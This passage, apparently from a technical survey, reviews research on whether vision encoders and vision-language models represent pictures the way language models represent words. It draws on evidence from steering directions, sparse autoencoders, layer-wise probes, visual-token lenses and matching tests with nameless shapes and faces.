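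Suppose the world has three equally likely states, a dog, a wolf and a teapot, and each embedding is a single number. The objective requires only that all views of one state get the same number, and that the numbers have an average of zero and a fixed spread. An image encoder could use 1, −1 and 0 for the three states, and a text encoder 1, 1 and −2, each rescaled to the required spread. Both satisfy the objective perfectly, but the image encoder places the dog and the wolf furthest apart, while the text encoder gives them the same number. Flipping the sign, the only rotation available in one dimension, doesn't make the two encoders match.

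The theorem has more content if related inputs sometimes connect different states, which its formal statement allows. But Balestriero and LeCun concede that the experiments don't meet its conditions, because captions don't fully determine the state of the world. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs produce better agreement, and that evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

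### Carrying a word into an image classifier

Two models could arrange things alike and still use that arrangement differently. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, therefore compared how internal states affect outputs. For each word, they looked for the direction at a given layer in which a small push most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. The method averages, over many inputs, how small changes at that layer alter the final layer. It then traces the word's output weights back through this average:

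v = Jᵀu

Here u is the list of weights used to score the word at the output, J is the averaged table of effects, and v is the word's direction at the chosen layer. An image classifier has output weights for categories instead of words, so the same calculation gives a direction for each category.

Murphy and Brostow paired 23 language models with 19 vision transformers that had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories and had never seen text. For each of the 437 pairs, they fitted one rotation from the language model's directions to the classifier's, using just under 600 category names, and tested it on 120 other categories. To make the test harder, they removed close relatives of the test categories from the fitting set.

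In the test, the researchers took the language model's direction for a category name, rotated it, and added it to every patch of 500 photographs as the classifier processed them. The classifier's score for that category rose by 3.10 relative to the others on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies the category's odds by about 20. A rotation fitted to shuffled names raised the score by 0.06. The effect was positive for every pair of models, and the transfer also worked from classifier to language model.

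The classifier's own direction raised the score by 13.5, so the rotated direction has only about 23% of its strength, or 20% in the reverse test. Because the scale is logarithmic, the difference in odds is far larger than these percentages suggest. The best unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%, so the weaker effect isn't mainly due to using a rotation.

About two-thirds of the rise also appeared in sibling categories, which share a parent in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A push towards one breed of dog mostly raised the scores of dogs in general. The part of the rise specific to the intended category was 0.96, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. The intended category beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. As with shared neighbours, most of the information that passes between the two models is about an object's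 broad category.

### Whether ImageNet's labels already contain language

The classifiers never saw text, but they learned ImageNet's categories, which come from WordNet's human-made classification of nouns. Their agreement with language models may be due to those nouns.

The labels transmit less of WordNet than this suggests. The classifier receives them as 1,000 unrelated numbers, and the loss penalizes confusing a beagle with a basset hound the same as confusing a beagle with a teapot. The classifier must therefore have learned from the photographs that the two breeds are related. The labels do set the boundaries between categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog and no category for scenes lit from the left. Murphy and Brostow's result shows that once nouns have fixed the categories, pictures alone arrange them partly as text does, but it doesn't show that a network would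 learn to represent those categories without the nouns.

Murphy and Brostow's results for DINO models make the objection harder to dismiss. The activations of DINO models, the internal states that inputs produce, agree with those of language models. To test whether the directions also agree, Murphy and Brostow added a linear probe to DINOv2 and DINOv3 so that the models had categories to score. The directions shared 0.140 of their neighbours with those of language models, less than the 0.174 for a baseline with randomised layers. This agreement also declined as the models grew.

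Adding ImageNet's labels at the end was evidently not enough. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a network needs training all the way through to an output that carries meaning, whether words or categories. But this may also be a poor test of DINO. Its layers were never trained to pass their states on to a set of categories, so a probe added afterwards may not reveal how the network uses what it represents. Training classifiers on groups of images that have no common name would help separate the effect of the nouns from the effect of training towards a fixed set of outputs.

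### Language inside the pictures

Images can also contain written words, and *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* tested whether vision models represent what those words mean. The researchers printed each of about 1,500 words and names on 96 background photographs. They compared each image's embedding with that of the same photograph with the lettering scrambled, subtracting the second from the first. Averaging these differences for each word gave a direction for the word itself. They then measured how often a country's capital, or a word's synonym, was among its ten nearest neighbours in the whole vocabulary.

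| Model | Training | Capital found | Synonym found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Images only | 60% | 10% |
| DINOv3-H | Images only | 60% | 6% |
| DINOv3-L | Images only | 12% | 1% |
| DINOv2, three sizes | Images only | 0–2% | 0–1% |
| CLIP-B | Images and captions | 55% | 20% |
| Qwen3 text encoders | Text | 60–98% | 69–74% |
| Chance | – | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In DINOv3-H, the nearest neighbours of "germany" were "berlin", "vienna" and "edelweiss". The two largest DINOv3 models also grouped nouns by type and brand names by industry about as well as CLIP did. The researchers controlled for shared letters, so spelling can't explain these results. DINOv2 readily matched words that differ by one letter but hardly ever matched a country to its capital.

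DINOv3-H also linked printed words to photographs of the things they name. For more than half of 200 category names, the direction of the printed name was closer to the average embedding of photographs of that category than to the average for any of the other 999 categories. The researchers fitted no rotation, and the result held when they used only photographs without detectable writing. The 7-billion-parameter model that DINOv3-H had learned to imitate did worse on this test, and the researchers could not explain why.

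It is unclear how image-only training could teach such things. DINOv3's images come mainly from public Instagram posts, many of which presumably contain writing. A network could learn that the word "pizza" appears beside pizzas. It could also learn which words appear together in the same image, much as a language model learns from words that appear in the same sentence. The second route seems more likely for countries and capitals, since Germany and Berlin don't look alike, though flags and landmarks could link them visually.

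Text in the images isn't enough by itself. Fan and colleagues found readable text in half of the web images they used, but their 1-billion-parameter image-only encoder found none of the capitals. The largest version of DINOv2, which also has at least a billion parameters, did no better, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

To see what captions add, the researchers further trained several of these models to match captions with photographs that had no visible text. DINOv3-H's success with synonyms rose from about 2% to 11% when it had only four printed examples of each word. Its success with capitals fell, and the other nine models barely changed. Captions may have taught DINOv3-H new word meanings or made it easier to retrieve meanings it already represented. The experiment can't distinguish the two.

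### How much of the coupling needs captions

Balestriero and LeCun's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much captions add to the agreement between vision and language models on broad kinds. On the test with 1,024 items, the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.210 with a large CLIP image encoder and 0.154 with a smaller DINOv2. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, therefore reached about three-quarters of CLIP's agreement with the language model. Captions could contribute less than this comparison implies, because the CLIP encoder was larger, or more, because such a small collection mostly tests broad kinds.

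Neither captions nor the shared world seems to make vision match language closely in the finer detail of which items a model places near each other. In Koepke and colleagues' large collections, DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder were among the pairs that still agreed strongly, while DINOv2 and a language model shared almost no close neighbours. Captions thus left much of CLIP's detailed arrangement of pictures similar to that of a model trained without them.

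Paired training makes the clearest difference for particular words. CLIP found twice as many synonyms as the best image-only model, and in Liu and colleagues' matched training runs, captions helped most with models of car. But DINOv3-H matched printed names to photographs of things without paired training, so such training isn't the only way to connect vision with words. None of these studies tests whether separately trained models combine parts as a sentence does.

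The broad agreement between vision and language models mostly doesn't require the vision encoder to train on captions. Whether it requires language is harder to say, because some of the pictures used to train image-only encoders contain writing, and the classifiers' categories are based on nouns.

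## Probing the features inside the models

To find which parts of a network connect pictures with words, researchers examine single units, break embeddings into components and train probes on successive layers. Agreement between whole embedding spaces doesn't identify those parts. Researchers have used these methods on contrastive encoders and on the language models that receive an encoder's output in a VLM, where the connection may have a different origin.

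### Units that respond to pictures and to words

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described units inside CLIP's image encoder that respond to one concept in several forms. A unit is a single entry in the list of numbers a layer produces. One such unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, note that these units lie in the upper layers.

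Goh and colleagues also stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP's training data make this mistake less surprising. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that roughly half of CLIP's training images contain writing and that most of their captions repeat it. The writing in these images predicts the caption better than almost anything else, so an encoder can lower its loss by giving the writing a lot of weight.

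The spider unit is direct evidence that one part of CLIP groups pictures as language does, perhaps simply because all these pictures had "spider" in their captions. But a model can learn to link a printed name to a photograph without captions, as DINOv3-H did for some names. A few memorable units are also weak evidence about the thousands of others.

### Describing the parts of an embedding in words

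Gandelsman and colleagues developed a way to describe larger parts of CLIP's image encoder with text. It relies on the design of a vision transformer, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. The final embedding x is therefore, apart from a rescaling, a sum of contributions c from the layers. Within a layer, it is a sum over the attention heads, which are parallel components that each gather information from the patches in their own way. For a caption embedding t,

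x · t = c₁ · t + c₂ · t + … + cₘ · t

so every component has its own similarity to every caption. If a photograph scores 0.30 with "a red car", one head might supply 0.18 of that and another 0.02. To describe a head, the researchers collect its contributions over many images and search a large pool of texts for those whose embeddings account for most of the variation. If the best texts for a head are all names of colours, the head probably supplies information about colour.

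The method partly assumes what one might use it to test, because the pool contains only things that people can write down, and some text in it will always be the nearest match. Suppose a head's contributions vary along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where the first number tracks redness and the second tracks where the light comes from. If the pool contains colour words at (1, 0) but nothing about light, the best description is "red", although redness accounts for only 36% of the variation and the light for 64%. A list of fitting descriptions is therefore poor evidence that a component is language-like unless the researchers also report how much variation the descriptions leave out.

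### Features for one modality and features for both

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without consulting any text. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₚdₚ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. The list may contain thousands of directions, but the network can use only a few, often about twenty, for any one embedding. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Researchers call the directions features, and words come in only when they interpret a feature by looking at the images and captions for which its z is highest.

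Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. The embeddings came from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learned by predicting sequences instead of matching pairs. They first checked whether the features were reproducible by training the SigLIP 2 autoencoder five times from different random weights. Across all 4,096 features, the average match between two runs was only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the 512 features that accounted for about 99% of the total activation matched at 0.92. The rarely used features, such as one for yaks, may be meaningful, but another run could well miss them.

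The researchers scored each feature by dividing its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. A score of 1 means that the feature responds only to images, and 0 means only to captions. In all four models, features with scores near 0 or 1 accounted for nearly all the activation. A model would thus have separate features for dogs in photographs and dogs in captions, even though its encoders had learned to match the two.

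Yet many of these directions were almost useless for telling images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the autoencoder, which discards all but the highest scores. Suppose dog photographs score 5.2 on a "dog" direction and captions about dogs score 4.8. If only scores above 5 survive, the feature responds to the photographs and never to the captions. They also found many pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that have similar directions and tend to be active for matching images and captions. One feature for surfboards in pictures was linked in this way to a cluster of features for captions about surfing.

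If the selection step produces some of the separation, a different autoencoder should find more shared features. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) proves that whenever a completely separated list of image and caption features reconstructs a set of matched embeddings, another list exists in which every image shares features with its caption. The proof is limited because the second list may need one extra feature for every image-caption pair, in which case it could simply store each pair separately.

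Their practical remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. For an image with activations z and its caption with activations w, the penalty is

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If the image activates only the first feature and the caption only the second, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the first feature, it is √2, or about 1.41. Minimizing the penalty therefore encourages the autoencoder to use the same features for both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a different autoencoder, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each before choosing the next. For a photograph of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah", the first features it picks may be specific to images or to text, while later ones represent the zebra in both.

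In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) combined this one-at-a-time method with a small penalty that favours similar activations for an image and its caption. They first tested it on artificial data with known features. When image and text features shared directions, the version without the penalty recovered their pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.29, and the version with it reached 0.52. When they did not, both versions reached 0.82. The penalty therefore doesn't seem to create false shared features, and an autoencoder without it can miss real ones.

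They then applied both versions to six encoders. The table shows the ratio of image-caption alignment carried by shared features to that carried by one-modality features. It also shows how much recall, the rate at which a search finds the right match, fell after they removed the one-modality features.

| Encoder | Ratio, no penalty | Ratio, with penalty | Fall in recall, no penalty | Fall in recall, with penalty |
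|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP, larger | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that all of the alignment comes from shared features. For retrieval, this is nearly right for most of the encoders, but the smaller CLIP still lost a good deal of recall, and SigLIP 2's ratio of 1.48 would mean that about 40% of the alignment comes from one-modality features. The autoencoders also reproduced only 74% to 89% of the variation in the embeddings, so the results don't cover the rest.

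Their account of the modality gap is more convincing. A few very strong one-modality features behaved like constants added to every image or every caption, much like an extra number whose sign differs between images and captions. Removing the one-modality features nearly closed the gap. Other one-modality features represented things with no counterpart in the other modality, such as badly cropped photographs or typical patterns of names in text.

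*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) disputes the assumption behind such penalties that a concept has the same direction in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on images and on captions and chose 65 kinds of object from COCO, each with at least 50 images and 50 captions. For each kind, they picked the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished it. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees. Image and text features were also further apart than features from two autoencoders trained on the same modality, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the whole difference.

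This angle would make an ordinary autoencoder separate the modalities even without any selection effect. A single feature halfway between two directions 61 degrees apart loses about 26% of the squared length of each, while a separate feature for each direction loses nothing. Forcing images and captions to share a feature therefore makes the reconstruction less accurate. Lee and colleagues avoid this by training the autoencoders separately and pairing their features afterwards.

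The two accounts may describe much the same geometry. If the image direction for "dog" and the text direction for "dog" each consist of a common part and a part of their own, with all three parts at right angles, then a cosine of 0.49 means that the common part makes up about half of each direction's squared length. An autoencoder with a penalty would pick out the common part as a shared feature, and separate autoencoders would find the two complete directions. On either account, contrastive training makes the features for a pictured dog and a written dog similar but not identical.

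### From the look of a word to its meaning

Autoencoders trained on final embeddings can't show where in the network the representations of pictures and words become similar. Karki and colleagues tested every layer of several frozen encoders, presenting words as images printed in various fonts and sizes on various backgrounds. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to recognise 143 kinds of object in photographs and tested it on images of the printed names, then did the reverse. A probe can succeed only if the layer represents a photograph of a horse and the printed word "horse" similarly.

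Following Fan and colleagues, they compared a CLIP model, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder, all with about a billion parameters and trained on the same data. They adjusted every score for chance:

(accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

With four options, for example, 52% correct gives a score of (52 − 25) / 75, or 0.36. CLIP's recognition of objects in photographs rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and its recognition of printed words from about 60%. Transfer between the two began to rise noticeably only after 90%, roughly the last three layers of a 32-layer network. In DINO and the masked autoencoder, both kinds of recognition became good, but transfer stayed near zero in every layer.

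Further probes tested whether each layer represents a printed word's spelling (its letters or length), grammatical class (noun, verb, adjective or adverb) and meaning (such as whether it names an animal or a tool). In CLIP, spelling was detectable in early layers, grammatical class was most detectable in the middle layers and meaning became clear only about 90% of the way through the network. In the other two models, the probes for spelling did well, those for grammatical class did much worse and those for meaning hardly beat chance.

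Some of the apparent meaning could have come from spelling, because "horse" resembles other words in captions about horses. Karki and colleagues therefore measured whether a photograph of a horse lies closer to the printed word "horse" than to "house", using 90 such pairs. In the early and middle layers of all three models, the photographs were about equally close to both words. They were closer to the right word only in CLIP's last layers.

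CLIP's last layers also linked printed phrases to more than single objects. Given pictures of fruit, they matched phrases such as "3 apples" or "tiny orange" to the right picture more often than chance, but still infrequently. They did worst on phrases such as "apple right of banana". This is some evidence that CLIP represents relations, but it is far from showing that CLIP combines parts the way a sentence does.

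A larger image-only model, a DINO with 7 billion parameters trained on 8 billion images, narrowed the difference. Its deep layers showed clear transfer between photographs and printed names, though still less than CLIP's. Increasing the size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on a fixed set of images mostly improved the representation of spelling, so the extra images may have mattered as much as the extra size. Selecting training pictures that contained writing helped only modestly, even though it greatly improved the reading scores of Fan and colleagues' VLMs, so reading a word and connecting it with what it names seem to be different abilities.

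Like all probes, these can show that a layer contains information, but not that later layers use it. They can also succeed for trivial reasons. For example, longer words take up more space in a picture, so Karki and colleagues repeated the word-length test with blank rectangles in place of the words and subtracted the rectangles' score. Even after such corrections, a probe for nouns and verbs can't establish that CLIP relies on grammar.

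### What contrastive training does to word embeddings

Contrastive training also changes the text encoder. CLIP's text encoder has the same basic design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained only to predict the next word, so Wolfe and Caliskan could compare the two to study the effect of training for different purposes. They collected embeddings of 10,000 words in context from each layer of both models and calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings.

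In GPT-2's top layer, the average was 0.96, so almost all word embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction. Embeddings were also compared with people's ratings of how similar two words or sentences are, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The word scores come from each model's best layer.

| Measure | CLIP's text encoder | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between words, top layer | 0.24 | 0.96 |
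| Share of an embedding's length in its five largest numbers | 39% | over 97% |
| Agreement with people, 65 pairs of nouns | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Agreement with people, 3,500 pairs of verbs | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Agreement with people, pairs of sentences | 0.73 | at most 0.45 |

Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that training with images benefits the representation of language. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the images from that of the contrastive loss, which would have to keep different captions apart whatever it matched them with. Yang and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned contrastively on text alone gave an image encoder better targets than ordinary language models did, which suggests that the loss accounts for part of the gain. The two models that Wolfe and Caliskan compared also learned from different texts, one from captions and the other from web pages. Their comparison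 does show that one can't treat the text encoder as a fixed standard of language to which vision adapts.

### Reading visual tokens as words

A VLM's language model turns each visual vector from the connector into a series of internal states, one per layer, just as it does for a word. Researchers call such a vector a visual token. The simplest way to find out what a token represents is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying its last internal state by a matrix that gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier state h:

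scores = h · W

The highest-scoring words serve as a description of the state. If "blue" and "sky" score highest for the state of a sky patch, the model seems to represent the patch much as it represents those words.

The matrix the logit lens uses was trained only on the last layer, and to predict what comes next rather than describe what is there. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image patch showing the word "couch", for which the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which would continue the word or the phrase. The vocabulary is also mostly word fragments, so even a good match may be hard to read.

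Their alternative compares a visual token with words in sentences. They ran about 3 million short descriptions of images through the language model and stored the internal states of the words at eight layers. They then searched for the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to a given visual token. A patch of a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". To score the methods, they gave GPT-5 the picture with the patch marked and the five best matches, and asked it whether any of the matches fitted. On 1,020 cases that people also judged, GPT-5's agreement with them was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

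Across 15 VLMs, the new method made 68% of visual tokens readable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that uses the model's input vocabulary. The gap was widest in the early layers. In nine VLMs that the researchers assembled, the logit lens made fewer than a quarter of the tokens readable in those layers, while the new method stayed between 60% and 85% in nearly all layers. Visual tokens at the start of the language model resembled the states that words reach in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, more than the words' starting states. The connector therefore seems to deliver something closer to a word's meaning in context than to the word itself.

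Larger VLMs appeared to be an exception at first, with only 33% to 35% of tokens readable in two of them. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced this to a few stored words that were the nearest match for most tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they rescaled each number in the states to a common range, 50% to 80% of tokens were readable in all layers.

The standard for "readable" was generous, however, because GPT-5 also accepted words that were only conceptually related to the patch or that named something elsewhere in the picture. When the researchers kept a thousandth of the stored words, 58% of the tokens still counted as readable, compared with 72% for the full collection, so many tokens must need only a broad match. The descriptions also come from photo captions, which have the same drawback as the pool of texts used to describe CLIP's components. A token might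 contain the exact curve of a handle and still count as readable because it lies near "cup". Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the readable part of a token affects the VLM's answers.

The researchers assembled nine VLMs with CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2 as the encoder, and trained only the connector, on long captions. Tokens from DINOv2 were also consistently readable, although DINOv2 was trained without captions. The VLMs that used DINOv2 wrote worse descriptions of pictures, scoring 4.4 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8 for the others. On pictures of printed text, DINOv2's tokens matched generic words such as "screenshot", while CLIP's matched the printed words exactly.

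Training the connector to produce captions is thus enough to make a VLM's visual tokens resemble words, at least for broad content, without any contrastive pretraining. But the connector can't fully explain the resemblance, because the tokens were about as readable when it was a single matrix multiplication, which can rotate and stretch an embedding space but not reorganise it freely. DINOv2 must already have arranged pictures in a way that a language model can use, which fits the shared structure between models that have never trained together.

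### How a question changes the visual tokens

Language can also affect a VLM's visual tokens while the model processes a picture. Each position in the language model's input can draw only on earlier ones, so a question that follows the picture can't affect the visual tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) therefore put the question first. They tested Qwen 2.5 VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion) on simple pictures of coloured shapes.

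The questions asked for a count ("How many shapes are red?"), a yes or no, or the shape in a given position relative to another. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell from an object's visual tokens whether the question referred to that object. In Qwen, the probe's accuracy was near chance (50%) in the earliest layers and highest in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when no text came before the picture, or when the text described the shapes without asking anything or described shapes that weren't there. Asking about an object therefore changed its visual tokens in a way that merely mentioning it did not.

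Song and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this mark. They paired the same picture with two questions, one about a given object and one not, and subtracted the object's states under the second question from its states under the first. Averaging the difference over many pictures gave a direction for "the question is about this". They added the direction to objects the question was not about, or subtracted it from objects it was about, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For instance, when they asked how many green shapes there were and added the direction to a blue cross, the answer went from 1 to 2.

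On cases the model had first answered correctly, the intervention succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other tasks. Random directions of the same length did consistently worse. A direction from one task mostly worked on the others, but the one from the spatial task did not work on counting. Directions from the artificial pictures also worked on 100 photographs from COCO. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the representation changed the answer. They don't show that the mark is the only mechanism, which Song and colleagues acknowledge for counting.

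In later layers, the question also changed how strongly the tokens represented an object's properties. The researchers estimated a direction for each colour and shape from pictures shown without text, then measured how far each object's tokens pointed along it. Asking the model to focus on shape increased this measure for shape much more than for colour, and asking about colour did the opposite. When two shapes overlapped, asking about the one in front increased the measure for both its colour and its shape, though the prompt mentioned neither.

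To test whether this late change matters, they froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onwards. They then used the logit lens at the last word of the prompt to track how strongly the model preferred the right colour over the colour of another object in the picture. The preference weakened whichever layer the freezing started from, even when it was one of the final layers. Freezing blocks every change to the tokens, so this test alone can't show that losing the strengthened colours and shapes caused the weakening.

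In these experiments, the words of a question reorganise the representation of a picture in the language model's layers. This is a different link between vision and language from the one that captions might produce during pretraining. An encoder that had never seen a caption could supply the visual tokens for the same process, though Song and colleagues did not test one.

### Whether vision training changes how a model handles text

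If vision and language became one system inside a VLM, learning to see should also help with text that describes something visual. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested this by comparing language models before and after vision training, pairing Qwen 2.5 with the language model inside Qwen 2.5 VL, and Mistral Nemo with the one inside Pixtral.

The models had to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing of up to eight shapes. They received either the drawing or the computer code that produces it, which lists the end points of every line in shuffled order. An answer counted as correct only if both numbers were right. The VLMs did far better with the drawing than with the code. With the code, they did about as well as the language models without vision training, and neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning changed that. A third model, LLaVA, did poorly with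 the drawings too, getting only 6% right, so Singh and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

Singh and colleagues also compared the internal states that the models formed while processing the code. They used a linear probe to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums, from 0 to 8, using 12,000 generated scenes. In a second test, they used InfoNCE to fit one matrix to the language model's states and another to DINOv2's embeddings of the drawings, then measured how often the matching drawing and code were closest among 256 pairs. In both tests, the states of the trained language models did better than those of a network with random weights, but vision training brought no clear improvement. Ordinary captions from COCO gave the same pattern. They conclude that vision training taught the language models to use visual tokens when present, without making their representation of text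 more visual.

The researchers tested whether text training had already given these models all the visual structure they could acquire. They gave a copy of Qwen 2.5 VL with 7 billion parameters only the code, without the question or the right counts, and trained it to reproduce the internal states that the original model formed from the drawing. Afterwards, the copy generally did better than both the original and the text-only model on the code version, including on drawings with more shapes than the four it had trained on. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples, and the copy's score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 72.5% to 70.1%.

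The usual training had therefore left room for improvement. However, this conclusion rests mainly on one artificial task, and code that lists line coordinates is an unusual way to describe a picture. A model might represent "a cup near the edge of a table" more visually and still fail to work out angles from numbers. The probes on COCO captions make this less likely, but they measure only structure that a linear map can match to the embedding of a whole image.

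## Behavioural tests with things that have no name

A VLM's internal states may contain visual detail that never affects its answers. If the model handles pictures by putting them into words, it should do better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when its internal states distinguish things of both kinds. Shahgir and colleagues tested this with parts of real objects, drawn shapes and faces.

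### Matching parts, shapes and faces

All three tests used the same four-way matching question, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Shahgir and colleagues scored each model in three ways. For direct answers, they wrote the start of the reply so that the model had to continue with a letter. For reasoned answers, they asked it to think step by step first. For the third score, they used the language model's internal states instead of its answer. They took the states for the patches around each marked item and chose the candidate whose states were most similar to those of the reference, using whichever layer worked best.

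The object parts came from SPair-71k, a collection of photographs that marks the same points on every bicycle, sheep or aeroplane. The researchers sorted these points by hand into those with well-known names and those without, which gave more than 11,000 questions of each kind. The familiar shapes were ten common ones, such as a star and a circle. A program made each new shape, a squiggle, by drawing a smooth curve through randomly scattered points.

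The familiar faces were celebrities the VLM could name, and the unfamiliar ones came from a collection of synthetic faces. A single image generator then produced four new pictures of each person, real or invented, so its artifacts couldn't reveal the answer. All the faces were of East Asian men, which ruled out matching by gender or ethnicity.

These are the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B, a version with 8 billion parameters:

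| Items to match | Direct answer | After reasoning | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Object parts without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Known faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The contrast is sharpest for shapes. The model matched familiar shapes almost perfectly but got only 57.1% of squiggles right, and reasoning in words lowered its accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%. Choosing by its internal states would have given the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. Shahgir and colleagues take this as support for their view that the model matches names where it can and otherwise relies on descriptions that are often false. For example, in a question about two cars, the 2-billion-parameter version placed candidates B and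 D both at the top of the rear window, although B was at the bottom, and then chose B. The logit lens gave a consistent result in another model, Gemma 3, producing "star" for a star and the irrelevant "legs" for a squiggle.

The three tests don't support this explanation equally. Familiar shapes led unfamiliar ones by 43 points in the model's direct answers but by only 14 in its internal states, so most of the difference arose in how the model used the information it had. For object parts, the lead was 13.5 points in the answers and 7 in the states. For faces, it was about 18 points in both. Qwen3-VL-8B's states already distinguished unknown faces less well than famous ones, perhaps because celebrities appear in so many training photographs. In the 2-billion-parameter version, however, the lead for faces was larger in the answers (36 points) than in the states (26 points).

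Comparing the model's answers with its internal states also gives the states an advantage, because the researchers supplied the position of every marked item, whereas the model had to find the labels and understand the question. These demands can't explain its trouble with squiggles, since it faced the same ones with familiar shapes and hardly made a mistake. Squiggles resemble one another more than a star resembles a circle, which may account for some of the difference.

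Paintings gave a similar result. Shahgir and colleagues asked models which of four paintings had the same style as a reference painting, counting the one by the same artist as correct. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 72.0% of the time when it could name the painters and 47.8% when it couldn't. Accuracy measured from its internal states also fell with painters it couldn't name, from 68.2% to 51.2%, so again the difference can't come entirely from how the model answers. The smallest Gemma model did no better with painters it could name.

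Names help people too, and Shahgir and colleagues did not test any human participants. A naming advantage alone therefore doesn't set these models apart from people.

### Learning names and learning to compare

To find out whether the name itself helps, Shahgir and colleagues kept the squiggles the same and taught two small models what to call them. The training pictures showed one or two squiggles, and the questions asked for a name, or whether a given name fitted. None required matching across two pictures. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of pictures, and tested them on squiggles they had never seen. Direct answers afterwards were as follows:

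| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings as names, such as "5F1FT3" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "Mary" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Object names, such as "anchor" | 86.0% | 50.5% |
| The matching task, tested on new squiggles | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Even meaningless names helped. After Qwen3-VL-2B learned object names, its reasoning consisted of calling the reference a stack of bricks and finding the candidate that was also one. However, learning names also raised the score of the internal states, so the shapes had become easier to tell apart inside the model. Matching labels may therefore explain only part of the gain.

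Training on the matching task worked better still, and the models had no learned names for the new squiggles. They also matched mazes, which look very different from squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99.0% right on mazes with a grid size of 3, 90.5% at size 5 and 62.8% at size 10. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that VLMs depend on names because of a shortcut they learned in training, and that the models' design allows direct visual comparison. A thousand training examples would probably not have been enough if the design prevented such comparison.

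The models may have learned something narrower than general visual comparison. After training on squiggles, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B's direct answers on real object parts rose from 36.6% to 52.3% for parts with names, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% for parts without. Gemma 3 4B gained 9.4 points on named parts and 2.1 on nameless ones. If the training had taught the models to compare pictures without words, accuracy should have risen at least as much on nameless parts as on named ones. The evidence from faces was mixed, with Qwen3-VL-2B gaining more on unknown faces and Gemma more on known ones.

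The training taught Qwen3-VL-2B more than the multiple-choice format. After the training, the model also got better at describing the differences between two scenes in its own words, and its average score from a judging model rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of 10. Shahgir and colleagues trained only small models, whose scores on squiggles had started close to guessing, and larger models may have less to gain.

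### Visual information that goes unused

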